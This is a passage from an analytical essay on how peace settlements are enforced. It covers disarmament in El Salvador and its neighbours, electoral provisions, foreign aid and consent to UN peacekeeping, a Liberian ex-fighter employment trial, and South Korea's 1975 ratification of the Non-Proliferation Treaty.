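| Outsiders present while the rebels disarmed | 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | a few hundred UN military and police observers | about 150 UN military observers and a civilian mission |
| Main terms for the rebels | land and resettlement zones | legal party, new police, smaller army, land | legal party, smaller army, indigenous rights |
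| Political violence afterwards | some former rebels and soldiers rearmed | murders of several ex-rebel politicians | isolated murders |
| Homicides per 100,000 people, 1998 | 13 | 83 | 77 |

Nicaragua had the strongest guarantee of the three countries but, as Peceny and Stanley observed, the least stable peace. The Sandinistas lost an election in February 1990, and the Contras disarmed over the following months in UN-secured zones. The new president, Violeta Chamorro, kept the Sandinista general Humberto Ortega as head of the army. She had promised the Contras land, but much of it came late or not at all, and from 1991 bands of them took up arms again. Peceny and Stanley inferred that armed protection does not by itself produce a stable peace. They credited the more stable peace in the other two countries to local leaders who adhered to democratic norms and institutions under a mix of international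 pressure and opportunity.

But the paratroopers left Nicaragua once the Contras had disarmed, so they could hardly have prevented the later fighting. Walter claimed only that a guarantee gets the parties through the transition, and in Nicaragua it did. Afterwards the Contras had little control over the army and police of the state they had fought, which was as much a failure of power-sharing as of liberal reform.

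The ranking of the three countries also depends on whether violent crime is counted along with political violence. Burgerman, writing five years after Peceny and Stanley, judged peace durable in all three. By then crime was the greater danger, and it was far worse in the two countries that Peceny and Stanley had considered more successful. In El Salvador, which had about 6 million people, the 1998 homicide rate implies some 5,000 killings that year, compared with an average of a little over 6,000 a year during the war. A study summarised by GSDRC, a governance research service, found a cycle of social exclusion, crime and weak government in Central America after the wars. Advocates of liberal peace-building had expected peace, democracy and development to reinforce one another.

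Crime on this scale did not send the guerrillas back to war, so it is no evidence that they needed foreign soldiers. But it does make it harder to believe that liberal institutions kept the peace, especially in Guatemala. Peace held there even though voters rejected the constitutional reforms in a 1999 referendum and, as Burgerman found, peace had done nothing to reduce inequality in landholding, which the accords dealt with directly. Guatemala's guerrillas had only about 3,000 fighters and had been no match for the army since the early 1980s, so they gave up little protection by disarming. The peace was also less than five years old when Peceny and Stanley published, and Walter counted a settlement as a success only if it lasted at least five years.

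### How El Salvador's guerrillas disarmed

El Salvador is a better test because its guerrillas had more to give up. The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of five armed groups, was strong enough in November 1989 to occupy parts of the capital for days. Its leaders had good reason to fear disarmament. Burgerman writes that in the 1970s the military's party turned to fraud when an opposition coalition unexpectedly won a majority. In the early 1980s, death squads murdered thousands of suspected leftists, including politicians who had never carried a weapon.

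At first the FMLN wanted to abolish the army or merge its own forces into it. In September 1991 it dropped this demand, and the government agreed that former guerrillas could join a new civilian police force. The two sides signed the full accords at Chapultepec in Mexico City in January 1992. According to Boyce (1995), the guerrillas were to lay down their arms and compete in free elections in return for reforms that the UN's mediator, Alvaro de Soto, called a "negotiated revolution".

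UN observers had arrived six months earlier, while the war continued. A 1990 human rights agreement let them visit any place without notice, including barracks and prisons, so the government accepted intrusive inspection before the FMLN had handed in any weapons. Burgerman, in *Building the Peace by Mandating Reform*, notes that members of the UN's negotiating team were strongly committed to human rights. After the ceasefire the mission grew to include several hundred military and police observers. They had no mandate to fight for either side. They gave the FMLN some protection, because the government depended on American aid and any abuse they reported would put that aid at risk, but this fell well short of a security guarantee.

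The changes to the army protected the FMLN more directly. The government cut the army by about half, disbanded the battalions that the FMLN feared most, and limited the army's role to national defence. Three Salvadoran civilians reviewed the officer corps and recommended removing or transferring about a hundred officers. President Alfredo Cristiani delayed the departure of the most senior officers until mid-1993, by which time the FMLN had formally disarmed. In terms of the acceptance rule, a smaller army under civilian control reduced both the chance of an attack on former guerrillas and the damage it could do.

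Police reform mattered even more to people who were going home to villages and running for office. According to USIP's *El Salvador*, the accords dissolved three security forces under military oversight and replaced them with a civilian police force. Former guerrillas could fill a fifth of the posts, former members of the old National Police another fifth, and people from neither group the rest. The posts gave individual recruits a paid job, and they also protected the FMLN as a whole, because the people who would have arrested or shot its members now had FMLN veterans among their colleagues. But the new force began work only in 1993, and the old National Police lasted until the end of 1994. In the meantime, police cadets under UN supervision patrolled some of the areas that the FMLN had controlled.

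Land was the main material benefit. A UN proposal of October 1992 provided for transfers to about 47,500 people: 7,500 former guerrillas, 15,000 former soldiers, and 25,000 civilians who had occupied farms in the war zones. The programme gave the fighters land they had not had before, and it also protected the civilians from the old owners, who could have evicted them once the FMLN withdrew. Transfers went slowly, and USIP describes the accords' social and economic programmes as limited, so land alone is unlikely to have persuaded the FMLN to disarm.

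Legal status as a party gave the FMLN a political future. Its fighters were to demobilise in five groups of roughly equal size, each timed to match steps by the government. When the government moved two of the old security forces into the army under new names, the FMLN held back its first group. It stopped demobilising again in the autumn over land, which prompted the UN's October proposal. The authorities registered the FMLN as a party on 14 December 1992, and the last group demobilised the next day, six weeks late. Because the timetable linked demobilisation to legalisation, the FMLN did not go through a period as neither an army nor a legal party.

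The FMLN had not, however, given up all its weapons. In May 1993 an explosion at a garage in Managua, Nicaragua's capital, exposed a large store of arms, including surface-to-air missiles, that belonged to its largest faction. The faction's leaders said they had not trusted the government or the army. They seem to have shared Walter's doubts about disarming in turns, because for at least five months after the last group had demobilised, the FMLN relied partly on weapons it had agreed to give up for its safety.

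The FMLN then disclosed more than a hundred other caches in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras, and the UN oversaw the destruction of the weapons by August. No foreign force compelled the FMLN to do this or protected it afterwards. But it faced an election in ten months and could have lost its registration as a party. Gunmen killed several FMLN figures before the vote, and the party still took part. In March 1994 it won 21 of the 84 seats in the legislature and lost the presidency by about two to one. It did not return to war, and in 2009 it won the presidency. Project Syndicate's *The Political Economy of Peace* (2012) judged that power had alternated smoothly between the FMLN and its right-wing rival, ARENA.

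### What elections give outside monitors

In *Electing Peace*, Aila Matanock explains such cases without assuming that anyone's identity changed. She studied electoral participation provisions, which are clauses in a peace agreement that let both the rebels and the government compete as parties in postwar elections. No agreement contained one before 1989, but almost half of those signed since then do.

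Her argument starts from the commitment problem. Peacekeepers could use force against a party that breaks an agreement, but they are expensive, and most of their mandates do not allow them to reverse a seizure of power or retaliate for it. Elections give outsiders a cheaper way to enforce an agreement. Cheating on a peace agreement can be subtle, but an election has public stages on known dates, such as the registration of parties and the counting of votes. Donors and observers can agree in advance on what counts as a breach at each stage and withhold money or recognition if they see one. Because they give up little by doing so, combatants can believe they will.

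The earlier example of conditional payment shows why detection matters. If the payer always notices breaches, an actor that would lose future payments worth 90 will not commit a breach that gains it 40. If the payer notices only three breaches in ten, the expected loss is 27 and the actor cheats. If regular elections raise detection to six in ten, the expected loss is 54 and the actor complies, although the payer has not added any money. In this example, the payer has to detect about 44 per cent of breaches to deter cheating.

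Nepal is one of her examples. The Maoist rebels signed a peace agreement in 2006, won the first elections in 2008 and fell to third place in 2013. Outsiders monitored the elections and offered incentives, including a trust fund for the Maoists, and the party did not go back to war after its defeat. The elections gave the Maoists a legal route to power and gave donors a date to check the party's conduct.

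Matanock's data cover 122 peace agreements and 388 civil conflicts. Fighting resumed after 40 per cent of the settlements signed between 1975 and 2005. Settlements with participation provisions were 80 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to produce lasting peace than those without. If a third of the settlements had such provisions, for instance, and nothing else distinguished them, about 85 per cent of that third would have lasted, against about 47 per cent of the rest.

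Settlements with provisions probably differed from those without them in several other ways. All the settlements with provisions date from after the Cold War, when foreign powers had less reason to restart a war, so the fairest comparison leaves out earlier settlements. Rebels who expect to win votes are also more likely to ask for elections and less likely to need a war. Matanock's theory predicts more specifically that the provisions should work best where the parties clearly expect outsiders to be involved. Popularity alone would not easily explain such a difference, because popular rebels would do well with or without foreign observers. However, two of her main case studies are El Salvador and Guatemala, so her book and Peceny and Stanley's article are not fully independent evidence.

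Angola's settlement also had participation provisions, but its war resumed after the 1992 vote. The UN had sent about 350 military observers, roughly as many as it sent to El Salvador. But the Angolan rebels, UNITA, still had much of their army when they lost the election, and they had diamonds to pay for it. They stood to gain far more by breaking the agreement than election monitors could take away. Elections seem to enforce a settlement only after the parties have given up most of their capacity to fight. In El Salvador, this had largely happened under the agreed timetable fifteen months before the vote.

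Matanock distinguishes participation provisions from democratisation. Most of these provisions constrain the election result, for example through ethnic quotas, so that each side gets roughly the power it expected. In Peceny and Stanley's account, by contrast, combatants come to accept democracy itself. The two accounts should therefore imply different outcomes once the outsiders leave. The UN mission in El Salvador closed in 1995, after American aid to the region had fallen sharply, and the peace held. The combatants' outlook may have changed, but the former rebels' party also had seats and town halls by then that it could lose by returning to war, whatever foreign donors did.

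### Exhausted armies and departing patrons

All three wars ended around the time the Cold War did, and that timing may explain more than either theory. Burgerman describes the United States as the main funder of both the Salvadoran military and the Contras. President George H. W. Bush ended the policy of opposing negotiations with Marxist insurgents and supported UN mediation. The FMLN lost a friendly government in Nicaragua when voters removed the Sandinistas in 1990. An army or rebel movement that is about to lose its patron has less to gain by refusing a settlement, so it will accept one with weaker protection.

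The order of the settlements fits this explanation. According to Burgerman, the United States gave much more military aid in the wars in Nicaragua and El Salvador than in Guatemala's, and those two wars ended first. American money also helps explain why the Salvadoran government accepted inspection. After soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests in 1989, Congress withheld half of the following year's military aid. This put the government and army under conditional financial pressure while the FMLN was bargaining over its safety.

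Exhaustion also pushed both sides toward a settlement. After the 1989 offensive, the FMLN knew that the capital would not rise in its support, and the army knew that ten years of American help had not defeated the guerrillas. This is consistent with Walter's theory, since she had found that a stalemate helps once talks begin.

The three peace processes shared a regional plan and some of the same patrons, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes would be. In 1987 the presidents of five Central American countries jointly promised ceasefires, free elections and an end to support for one another's rebels. Nicaragua's war also involved its neighbours directly. XCEPT's *Arias Peace Plan and the Esquipulas II Agreement* (2025) describes how the United States used Honduran territory as a base for operations against the Sandinistas.

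The change went beyond Central America. According to a review of Monica Duffy Toft's *Securing the Peace* (2010) in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, half of the civil wars of the 1990s ended in negotiated settlements because the West had lost interest in proxy wars. Walter's original data stop in 1990, so her finding could have been right for the period when foreign powers kept supplying combatants but too strict for the years after they stopped. But shared causes cannot explain why Nicaragua's peace was the least stable, so they do not undermine that part of Peceny and Stanley's comparison.

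### Whether police reform is a guarantee

Like rebels elsewhere who want foreign troops, the FMLN wanted a new police force because it feared what its enemies would do once it disarmed. But a security guarantee comes from a third party, and the FMLN's protection came mainly from inside El Salvador. The police posts reserved for its veterans were a form of power-sharing. Outsiders helped to train and supervise the force, but none promised to intervene if it turned against its new members.

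Walter could reply that the reform was believable only because the UN was there. The government's attempt to keep two of the old forces under new names supports her doubts about joint institutions run by recent enemies. The FMLN could detect that move and stop demobilising because it still had most of its fighters and both sides accepted an outside body as a judge. The hidden weapons also support her, because they show that a large part of the FMLN did not trust the reforms even after it had formally disarmed.

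El Salvador also fits the looser theory in Walter's 2002 book, which accepts verification in place of enforcement. Defending the theory this way means accepting Peceny and Stanley's main point, which was about force, but not their explanation. An FMLN that still feared its enemies but had obtained good protection against them would have behaved in much the same way as one that had come to believe in democracy. But counting every police reform under UN observation as a guarantee would stretch Walter's theory too far. Many settlements since 1989 have included such a reform, and a case like El Salvador could then never count against the theory.

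## UN peacekeeping missions and the effect of aid and conditional payments

In September 2007 the UN Security Council approved a peacekeeping mission for eastern Chad and the Central African Republic, where rebel groups were attacking civilians. It authorised more than 6,000 uniformed and civilian staff, at an estimated cost of $1.39 billion. Chad's government let the mission in but kept it out of politics. The government insisted that the rebels were mercenaries and that there was nothing to negotiate with them, so the UN settled for a mandate to protect civilians while the fighting went on. In less than three years the government wanted the peacekeepers to leave, and they had left by the end of 2010.

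Karreth, Passmore and Tir (2021), in the draft article *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring and Sustaining Civil War Party Consent to Peacekeeping*, trace the withdrawal to the government's mistaken expectation that the mission would strengthen its authority and help it repel its opponents. The government turned hostile when the mission did neither. Its position had also improved because in January 2010 it made peace with Sudan, which had backed many of the rebels. In terms of the acceptance rule, the government had reason to accept the mission in 2007 but to refuse it by 2010, because it gained less from the arrangement and refusing had become more valuable.

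### Consent with limits

Two commitment problems affect a peacekeeping mission. The first, which Walter studied, is between the warring sides, because rebels who disarm cannot be sure that the government will leave them alone afterwards. The second is between the warring sides and the mission. The UN commits troops, money and its reputation, but the host government can obstruct or expel the mission at any time and cannot bind itself not to. Foreign troops may solve the first problem by protecting the rebels, but the host can still obstruct or expel the mission.

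A government rarely needs to expel a UN mission to limit it. It can delay visas for senior staff, hold up supplies or fail to protect peacekeepers from attack. In Côte d'Ivoire, President Laurent Gbagbo put the peace process under domestic control and left the UN to supply money and technical help. After Joseph Kabila won the 2006 election in the Democratic Republic of Congo, he came to see the UN mission as an obstacle. According to Karreth and colleagues, the UN hesitated to challenge him over growing violence against civilians because it feared he would sideline or expel the mission. An overseer that needs its host's permission to stay may therefore oversee less strictly.

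Many limits on a peacekeeping mission are set before it arrives. In *Negotiating Peacekeeping Consent*, Amy Yuen, whose data Karreth and colleagues use, studied negotiations over peacekeeping in civil wars from 1947 to 2011. She recorded whether the fighters restricted the mission's tasks, the areas it could enter, or the number and nationality of its troops. She classed consent as partial if any party crucial to the peace process refused it, restricted if the parties agreed but set such limits, and unrestricted if they all agreed without limits. She left out limits that came from the UN's own politics.

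A party may want limits on a peacekeeping mission because it plans to attack. Peacekeepers can help such a plan, since a suspicious enemy might not stop fighting without them, and the pause gives both armies time to regroup. Yuen's example is Syria in 2012, where both sides agreed to a UN observer mission, bought more arms, reorganised their forces and went back to war. But a party that sincerely wants peace may ask for the same limits. A rebel group that fears an attack has good reason to keep inspectors away from its best positions. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army in Rwanda, sought restrictions on the UN force there because it did not trust the UN to carry out its task impartially.

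These two motives look alike from the outside. Yuen concluded that restrictions are a sign of a precarious ceasefire, whatever the motive behind them, and that consent does not reliably identify the parties who mean to keep the peace. Karreth and colleagues cite her less cautiously, as having found that full consent is crucial to lasting peace. Full consent may go with lasting peace partly because parties who already trust the process see no need for restrictions.

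### Past aid as a sign of future aid

Money might change the decision of parties who refuse or restrict a mission out of fear and self-interest. *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring Civil War Party Consent to Peacekeeping* (Karreth, Passmore and Tir, 2024), the published version of the draft, tests whether countries that had received more development aid were more likely to give unrestricted consent. It argues that past aid is a believable sign of future aid. Donors who have already invested in a country want the war to end so that their projects can resume and show results. Unlike donors with no presence there, who could offer only a promise, they already have offices, contracts and local partners, so they can pay out quickly.

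For the government, the expected aid helps make up for lost sovereignty and the concessions a settlement requires. Fewer than half of internal armed conflicts end in a government victory, according to earlier research cited in the draft, so a government that refuses to settle gives up the aid for an uncertain chance of winning. Aid to the government also protects the rebels, because donors pay in instalments and would probably stop if the government attacked people who had just disarmed. Rebels may also hope that some of the money will reach the areas they control.

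Karreth and colleagues measured aid commitments before the ceasefire, so that they would not mistake aid given as a reward for the ceasefire for something that caused it. They chose aid over trade or foreign investment because aid reaches governments directly and quickly. They added that, on a cynical view, governments can also siphon off aid more easily, which makes it a stronger incentive. They noted that the same can apply to rebels who control territory or have a real prospect of doing so.

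Aid was only loosely conditional on accepting peacekeepers. Donors dislike working in war zones, governments know this, and a peacekeeping mission makes aid projects more likely to continue. The study does not claim that donors told governments to accept peacekeepers or lose their aid. It therefore measures how dependent countries were on donors who might be expected to pay, rather than the effect of any particular offer.

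### How much money it takes

In their published study of 119 civil wars after the Cold War, Karreth, Passmore and Tir report that aid "significantly and substantially" raises the likelihood of unrestricted consent. The draft included up to 163 wars going back to 1947, of which 42, or about one in four, had unrestricted consent. The figures below come from the draft's separate analysis of 119 wars from 1990 to 2011.

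Karreth and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 25 per cent means odds of one to three. Because the number of wars was small, they used a Bayesian version that starts from a mild assumption that each factor has little effect. Their controls included the size and wealth of the economy, the length and deadliness of the war, the size of the government's army, and whether a major power or a neighbour was involved.

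For the 119 wars, the coefficient on aid is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.80 to 3.04. The odds of unrestricted consent are therefore about 6.6 (e^1.89) times as high when aid is two standard deviations higher. With that much more aid, a country that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of giving unrestricted consent would have a chance of about 69 per cent. The draft's rough summary, that such a country was "about 40–50% more likely" to consent, fits this calculation if it refers to percentage points.

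However, two standard deviations of aid, calculated from all the cases in the draft, is about $4.7 billion in commitments in the year before the ceasefire, far more than the $251 million the median country received. The table converts the coefficient into sums that donors might more plausibly offer, on the assumption that aid varied about as much across the 119 wars as across the full list.

| Extra aid in the year before the ceasefire | Odds multiplied by | Chance of unrestricted consent, starting from 25% |
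|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 1.1 | 27% |
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 33% |
| $2.35 billion | 2.6 | 46% |
| $4.7 billion | 6.6 | 69% |

On this estimate, raising a country from no aid to the median level therefore makes very little difference. Even with an extra billion dollars, the country is still twice as likely to refuse or restrict the mission as to accept it in full. Apart from a separate adjustment for the size of the economy, the equation gives each additional dollar the same effect on the odds in large and small countries, but a billion dollars would probably matter more in Liberia than in India.

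Governments with larger armies, by contrast, were less likely to give unrestricted consent. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of army size is −1.03, so doubling the army roughly halves the odds of unrestricted consent. By the same equation, offsetting that doubling would take about $1.8 billion in extra aid. Russia in Chechnya, India in several conflicts of the 1990s and Turkey in its Kurdish areas all received large amounts of aid and did not give unrestricted consent. Karreth and colleagues point to these countries' strategic interests and powerful armies. A government that expects to win by itself gains little from a settlement, and donors may not be able to pay enough to make one worthwhile.

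Indonesia allows a closer comparison because the same government faced the decision twice. In September 1999 it agreed to an international force in East Timor, after militias linked to its army had attacked the population for voting for independence. Karreth and colleagues treat this as an example of a country that received a lot of aid and consented without restrictions. But Indonesia was in a financial crisis, and foreign governments and lenders were threatening to withhold money, so the case fits coercion at least as well as payment. In Aceh, where another separatist movement was fighting, Indonesia ruled out a peacekeeping mission despite its dependence on donors, because it feared losing that province too. It later accepted a small monitoring mission of unarmed Europeans and Southeast Asians.

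There are other reasons to doubt that aid caused the consent. Donors may prefer countries where peace is already likely, and Karreth and colleagues could adjust only for differences they could measure. They could not compare the same war under different levels of aid, and they rejected the usual statistical substitutes for an experiment because these also affect peacekeeping directly. Their outcome measure also groups wars with restricted or partial consent with wars that had no consent, and in some of these nobody may have offered a mission to refuse. When the draft instead ranks consent on a four-step scale, the coefficient for the 119 wars falls to 1.18, and in one of the four samples the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero.

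The draft also did not test whether aid keeps a government from changing its mind, as Chad's did. It set out that hypothesis, but the data were still being collected, and the published title no longer includes the word "sustaining". A related article, *International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements After Civil War* (Karreth, Quinn and colleagues, 2023), argues that prior aid and international lenders with high economic leverage reduce domestic barriers to carrying out peace agreements. Lenders can lose that leverage, as happened in Chad, which began exporting oil in 2003 and repaid the World Bank's loans for its pipeline early in 2008, after a dispute over how it spent the revenue.

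### Conditional rewards compared with force

A government that has admitted a mission may keep the peace because it wants the rewards or because it fears the troops. In *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts*, Aila Matanock and Adam Lichtenheld compared these explanations using data they collected on the political, economic and legal conditional incentives used by UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012. Missions that used these incentives had a consistently lower risk of renewed conflict, whether or not they were also authorized to use force. Matanock and Lichtenheld concluded that military coercion was neither common nor necessary to keep the peace.

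That conclusion is stronger than the one in an earlier version of the work, *How Does International Intervention Work?* (Matanock 2017), which reported only that conditional incentives were "more consistently correlated" with lower risk than coercion was. A less consistent correlation could mean that force does nothing, or that it works in some wars but not others.

The rarity of coercion is weak evidence against security guarantees, because a guarantee that works does not have to be carried out. If a government leaves disarmed rebels alone because it expects foreign troops to shoot back, the troops never need to fire. Comparing missions with and without authority to use force is more informative, since that authority creates a threat even if the troops never act on it. But formal authority is a poor measure of the threat. Peacekeepers may have a strong mandate and no intention of using it,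 and the parties to the conflict soon find this out. Other missions rely on a separate army. In Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, French troops served alongside the UN, and a measure based only on the UN mission's own powers would miss the protection they gave.

The UN may also authorise force mainly where it expects trouble. In an invented example, 50 wars are easy and 50 are hard. Authority to use force cuts the risk of renewed war from 20 to 10 per cent in the easy wars and from 60 to 40 per cent in the hard ones. If the UN authorises force in 10 of the easy wars and 40 of the hard ones, fighting resumes in 17 of those 50 wars, or 34 per cent. In the 50 wars without such authority, it resumes in 14, or 28 per cent. Authorising force would therefore look slightly harmful, even though it reduced the risk in both groups. Matanock and Lichtenheld controlled for selection effects that they could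 observe, which should remove part of this distortion, but they could not control for what diplomats knew and never wrote down.

Conditional incentives could look more effective than they are. Donors can attach conditions only where there is a peace process with stages, dates and parties who want something from abroad, and wars with such a process might have ended well without the incentives.

*United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and the duration of post-civil conflict peace* (2017) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It found that civil war was less likely to recur as the number of UN troops rose, while other types of personnel had no such effect, and it attributed this to the troops' ability to defend the peace. If monitoring and rewards alone kept the peace, more observers should also have helped, because observers detect breaches. But a few observers may be enough, as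 in El Salvador. Both studies can be right if troops deter attacks during disarmament and rewards sustain compliance over the following years.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found, according to Karreth and colleagues, that smaller missions with the parties' consent and no mandate to use force were no less effective at producing lasting peace than robust enforcement missions. Her cases were civil wars between 1944 and 1997. Of 115 such wars, only 30 received a UN mission, and only 5 of those began before the end of the Cold War.

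Later research on where peacekeepers go, including Fortna's, mostly finds that the UN tends to send missions to deadlier and longer wars, and to wars that ended without a victory or a treaty. This is evidence against the possibility, suggested by Walter's data, that guarantors might choose the wars that are easiest to settle. It also makes the good record of peacekeeping as a whole more impressive. It does not settle whether force was unnecessary, because missions with consent start with parties who have agreed to cooperate, and an enforcement mission that does equally well without that agreement may be achieving more.

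### Ex-fighters in Liberia

Researchers cannot randomly assign security guarantees to civil wars, but they can randomly assign smaller payments to individuals. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied a programme in Liberia for men who had lived through the country's civil wars. Many were former fighters who lived off illegal mining or occupied rubber plantations. The charity Action on Armed Violence gave the men farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies to start work. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, the trial included 1,123 men in 138 communities in Bong and Sinoe counties.

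Offers were made at random, so the men with and without one should have been alike on average at the start. A later difference between the groups is therefore good evidence of the programme's effect, and stronger evidence than any of the studies of whole wars provides. Blattman and Annan estimated the effect on the men who accepted by scaling up the difference between the groups to allow for those who turned the offer down. For example, if three-quarters of the men accepted, and the group with offers spent three fewer hours a week on illicit work, the effect on those who accepted would be a reduction of four hours a week.

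Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted did more farm work and earned more from it. They spent less of their working time on illicit activities, though they had not given these up. They had also become less interested in fighting abroad. War had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire after Gbagbo refused to accept defeat in the 2010 presidential election, and recruiters were looking for experienced fighters in Liberia.

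The most useful result on payment came from men who never received their tools and supplies because of a failure in the programme, and who expected a cash payment later instead. They reduced their illicit work and their involvement with recruiters more than anyone else. Their training is unlikely to explain this, because training without capital seems to have achieved little. A man who had gone to fight in Côte d'Ivoire could hardly have collected the money, so the payment was conditional in practice. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on timing, in which only money still to come deters a breach.

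The comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because Blattman and Annan had not planned it. If the deliveries failed in places that were also harder for recruiters to reach, the men there would have seemed more restrained for that reason. The trial measured dealings with recruiters and interest in going to war, which are easier to change than a decision to fight.

### From individual men to armed groups

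These men had little to fear from accepting, because a farming course did not reveal their positions to an enemy or leave them unable to defend themselves. L in the acceptance rule was therefore close to zero. The trial is evidence that a future payment can keep someone from returning to violence, but it did not test whether payment can persuade a frightened group to disarm.

A commander also decides differently from his men. Blattman and Annan found that small changes in earnings had an effect, and concluded that a poor labourer may change his plans for a modest sum. A rebel leader may hope to control a ministry, a mine or the whole state, and the tools a programme hands out cannot match that. He may even oppose a programme that makes his followers less dependent on him, because it does not make peace any better for him and would make it harder to raise an army later.

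That effect on recruitment is the best reason to think that payments to individuals could restrain an organisation. In Addison and Murshed's model, it would raise c₁, the cost of fighting. But a commander who loses some recruits can offer better pay or recruit in the next district, and a trial that compares individual men cannot show whether the total number of fighters fell.

Evidence from Burundi is less encouraging. Matanock's *Experiments in Post-Conflict Contexts* describes a study that compared former fighters who had received help from a reintegration programme with others still waiting because of delays. The programme did not change which leaders the men supported or make them more satisfied with life after the war. A commander can still call on men who take the money if they stay loyal to him.

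Matanock sees a wider mismatch in the research. Theories of why peace agreements fail mostly concern leaders and whole groups, while the experiments mostly test development programmes on individuals and communities, often without measuring whether conflict returned. She suggests survey experiments with elites as one way to narrow the gap. She also cites research that found the World Bank's post-conflict assistance had little systematic effect on whether wars resumed. That assistance went to whole countries, so it is closer than the Liberian trial to what donors offer governments, and the finding is a reason to be wary of any claim that aid alone keeps the peace.

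### Groups that pretend to want peace

Offering money for peace gives every group a reason to say it wants peace. Herbert (2020), in *Lessons from the use of aid conditionality in peace processes*, lists feigned commitment among the main risks of conditional aid, and adds that outside incentives can cause armed groups to split. One study in her review found that conditions may encourage talks and ceasefires but are "poor tools" for reducing rebels' predatory behaviour or getting them to agree a settlement. Another found that conditional aid had been ineffective in practice and had sometimes made conflicts worse. Talks and ceasefires are easy to enter and leave, so a group interested only in the money would take these steps.

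The usual answer is to pay a group only after it has done something that a dishonest group would refuse to do. Suppose donors pay 10 for each stage of disarmament that inspectors confirm. A group that intends to keep the peace loses 4 by giving up its weapons, so it gains 6 overall. A group planning an attack needs its weapons and would lose 25, so it refuses. If donors paid the 10 for a signature alone, both groups would sign.

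Conditional payments work only if inspectors can check what donors are paying for. If the group planning an attack limits inspectors to a few camps and hands in its oldest rifles, it may lose only 5 and make a profit. The restrictions that Yuen studied are therefore a warning sign for donors as well as for the other side. Donors could pay less for restricted access, or nothing until inspectors can go everywhere.

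But strict conditions also exclude groups that are sincere but afraid. A group that wants peace but expects an attack might put its loss from disarming at 18, so it would turn down a payment of 10, just as the dishonest group does. Raising the payment to 26 is a poor remedy because it would attract both groups. In this example, a security guarantee would make the payment a better test of intentions. If it reduced the frightened group's expected loss to 8, that group could accept the original 10, but the guarantee would do nothing for the group that wanted its weapons for an attack.

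Donors also have to stop paying when a group fails the test, and they often don't. They have different aims and dislike coordinating, and some ignore agreed conditions that get in the way of their own projects. In the earlier example, future payments worth 90 deterred a breach that would gain the recipient 40. If donors who supply 60 per cent of the money keep paying after the breach, the recipient loses only 36 and still gains from the breach. Cutting off aid can also hurt civilians who had no part in the breach, which makes the threat harder to carry out and so less credible.

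A study by James Boyce that Herbert cites found that conditions on aid can influence governments that depend heavily on it but have little effect on rebels who cannot receive it directly. Donors could pay individual fighters, as in Liberia, or a rebel movement that has become a legal party. Until a movement becomes legal, the most donors can do for it may be to threaten to withhold aid from the government if it attacks the rebels, and that helps only if the rebels believe the threat.

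## South Korea and the acceptance of nuclear inspections

South Korea agreed to international nuclear inspections in March 1975, while its president, Park Chung Hee, was secretly trying to build nuclear weapons. He was in a stronger position than the rebels in the earlier cases, with a large army and tens of thousands of American troops in the country. Canada was offering to sell him a reactor if he accepted the inspections, and the United States later threatened to withhold money and protection if he continued trying to build weapons. Government records show the order in which these offers and threats were made, which makes some of them unlikely causes of his decision to accept inspections.

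### What the treaty asks and offers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, these members accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV confirms their right to civil nuclear energy and promises them access to the technology.

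Brown (2012) explains in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* that safeguards verify that a state is not misusing its civil plants and can account for its nuclear material. The state declares what it has, and inspectors compare its records with what they find on site. They count fuel, take measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program* (Stern and Pepper, 2013) distinguishes detecting diversion at known sites from providing assurance that no undeclared sites exist. In the 1970s inspectors concentrated on known sites.

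How much inspectors can detect depends partly on the type of reactor. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for use in power stations or bombs. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang 2017) explains that the American reactors South Korea was buying used enriched uranium from the United States and were fairly easy to inspect. Canada's heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which many countries sell, and operators can refuel them without shutting them down, so inspectors have more trouble tracking the plutonium.

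The treaty contains no promise to defend its members, and many rely on an ally for defence. In November 1974 South Korea's foreign minister assured Canada that his country had no plans for nuclear weapons because it was under the American "nuclear umbrella", meaning that the United States might use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea.

### Canada's reactors and the vote to ratify

South Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it for almost seven years, pointing out that China and North Korea had not joined. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes how President Nixon decided in 1970 to withdraw some 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, over President Park Chung-hee's strong objections. Park came to fear that the United States would abandon him if its wider interests required it, and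 he started a secret weapons programme, Project 890. In 1972 his government chose plutonium as the route to a bomb.

Most historians had credited American pressure for the decision to ratify. Jang compared South Korean, Canadian and American archives and found that Canada was the main influence. Canada and South Korea had nearly finished an agreement on reactor sales when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Canada then demanded stricter controls. Its cabinet worried that pushing too hard would lose the sale to the United States, but in December it made ratification a condition of the sale. On 20 January 1975 the Canadian ambassador told Seoul that Canada would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused.

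Three days later senior officials agreed to recommend ratification. The prime minister approved it within a month. Park approved it on 7 March, and the National Assembly, which Park controlled, did so on 19 March. The American embassy had suspected a weapons programme since the previous summer, but Washington agreed on an assessment only at the end of February. In January the State Department had told Canada that it had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with South Korea. On 4 March, after the prime minister had approved ratification but before Park had, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instructed the embassy to press for it.

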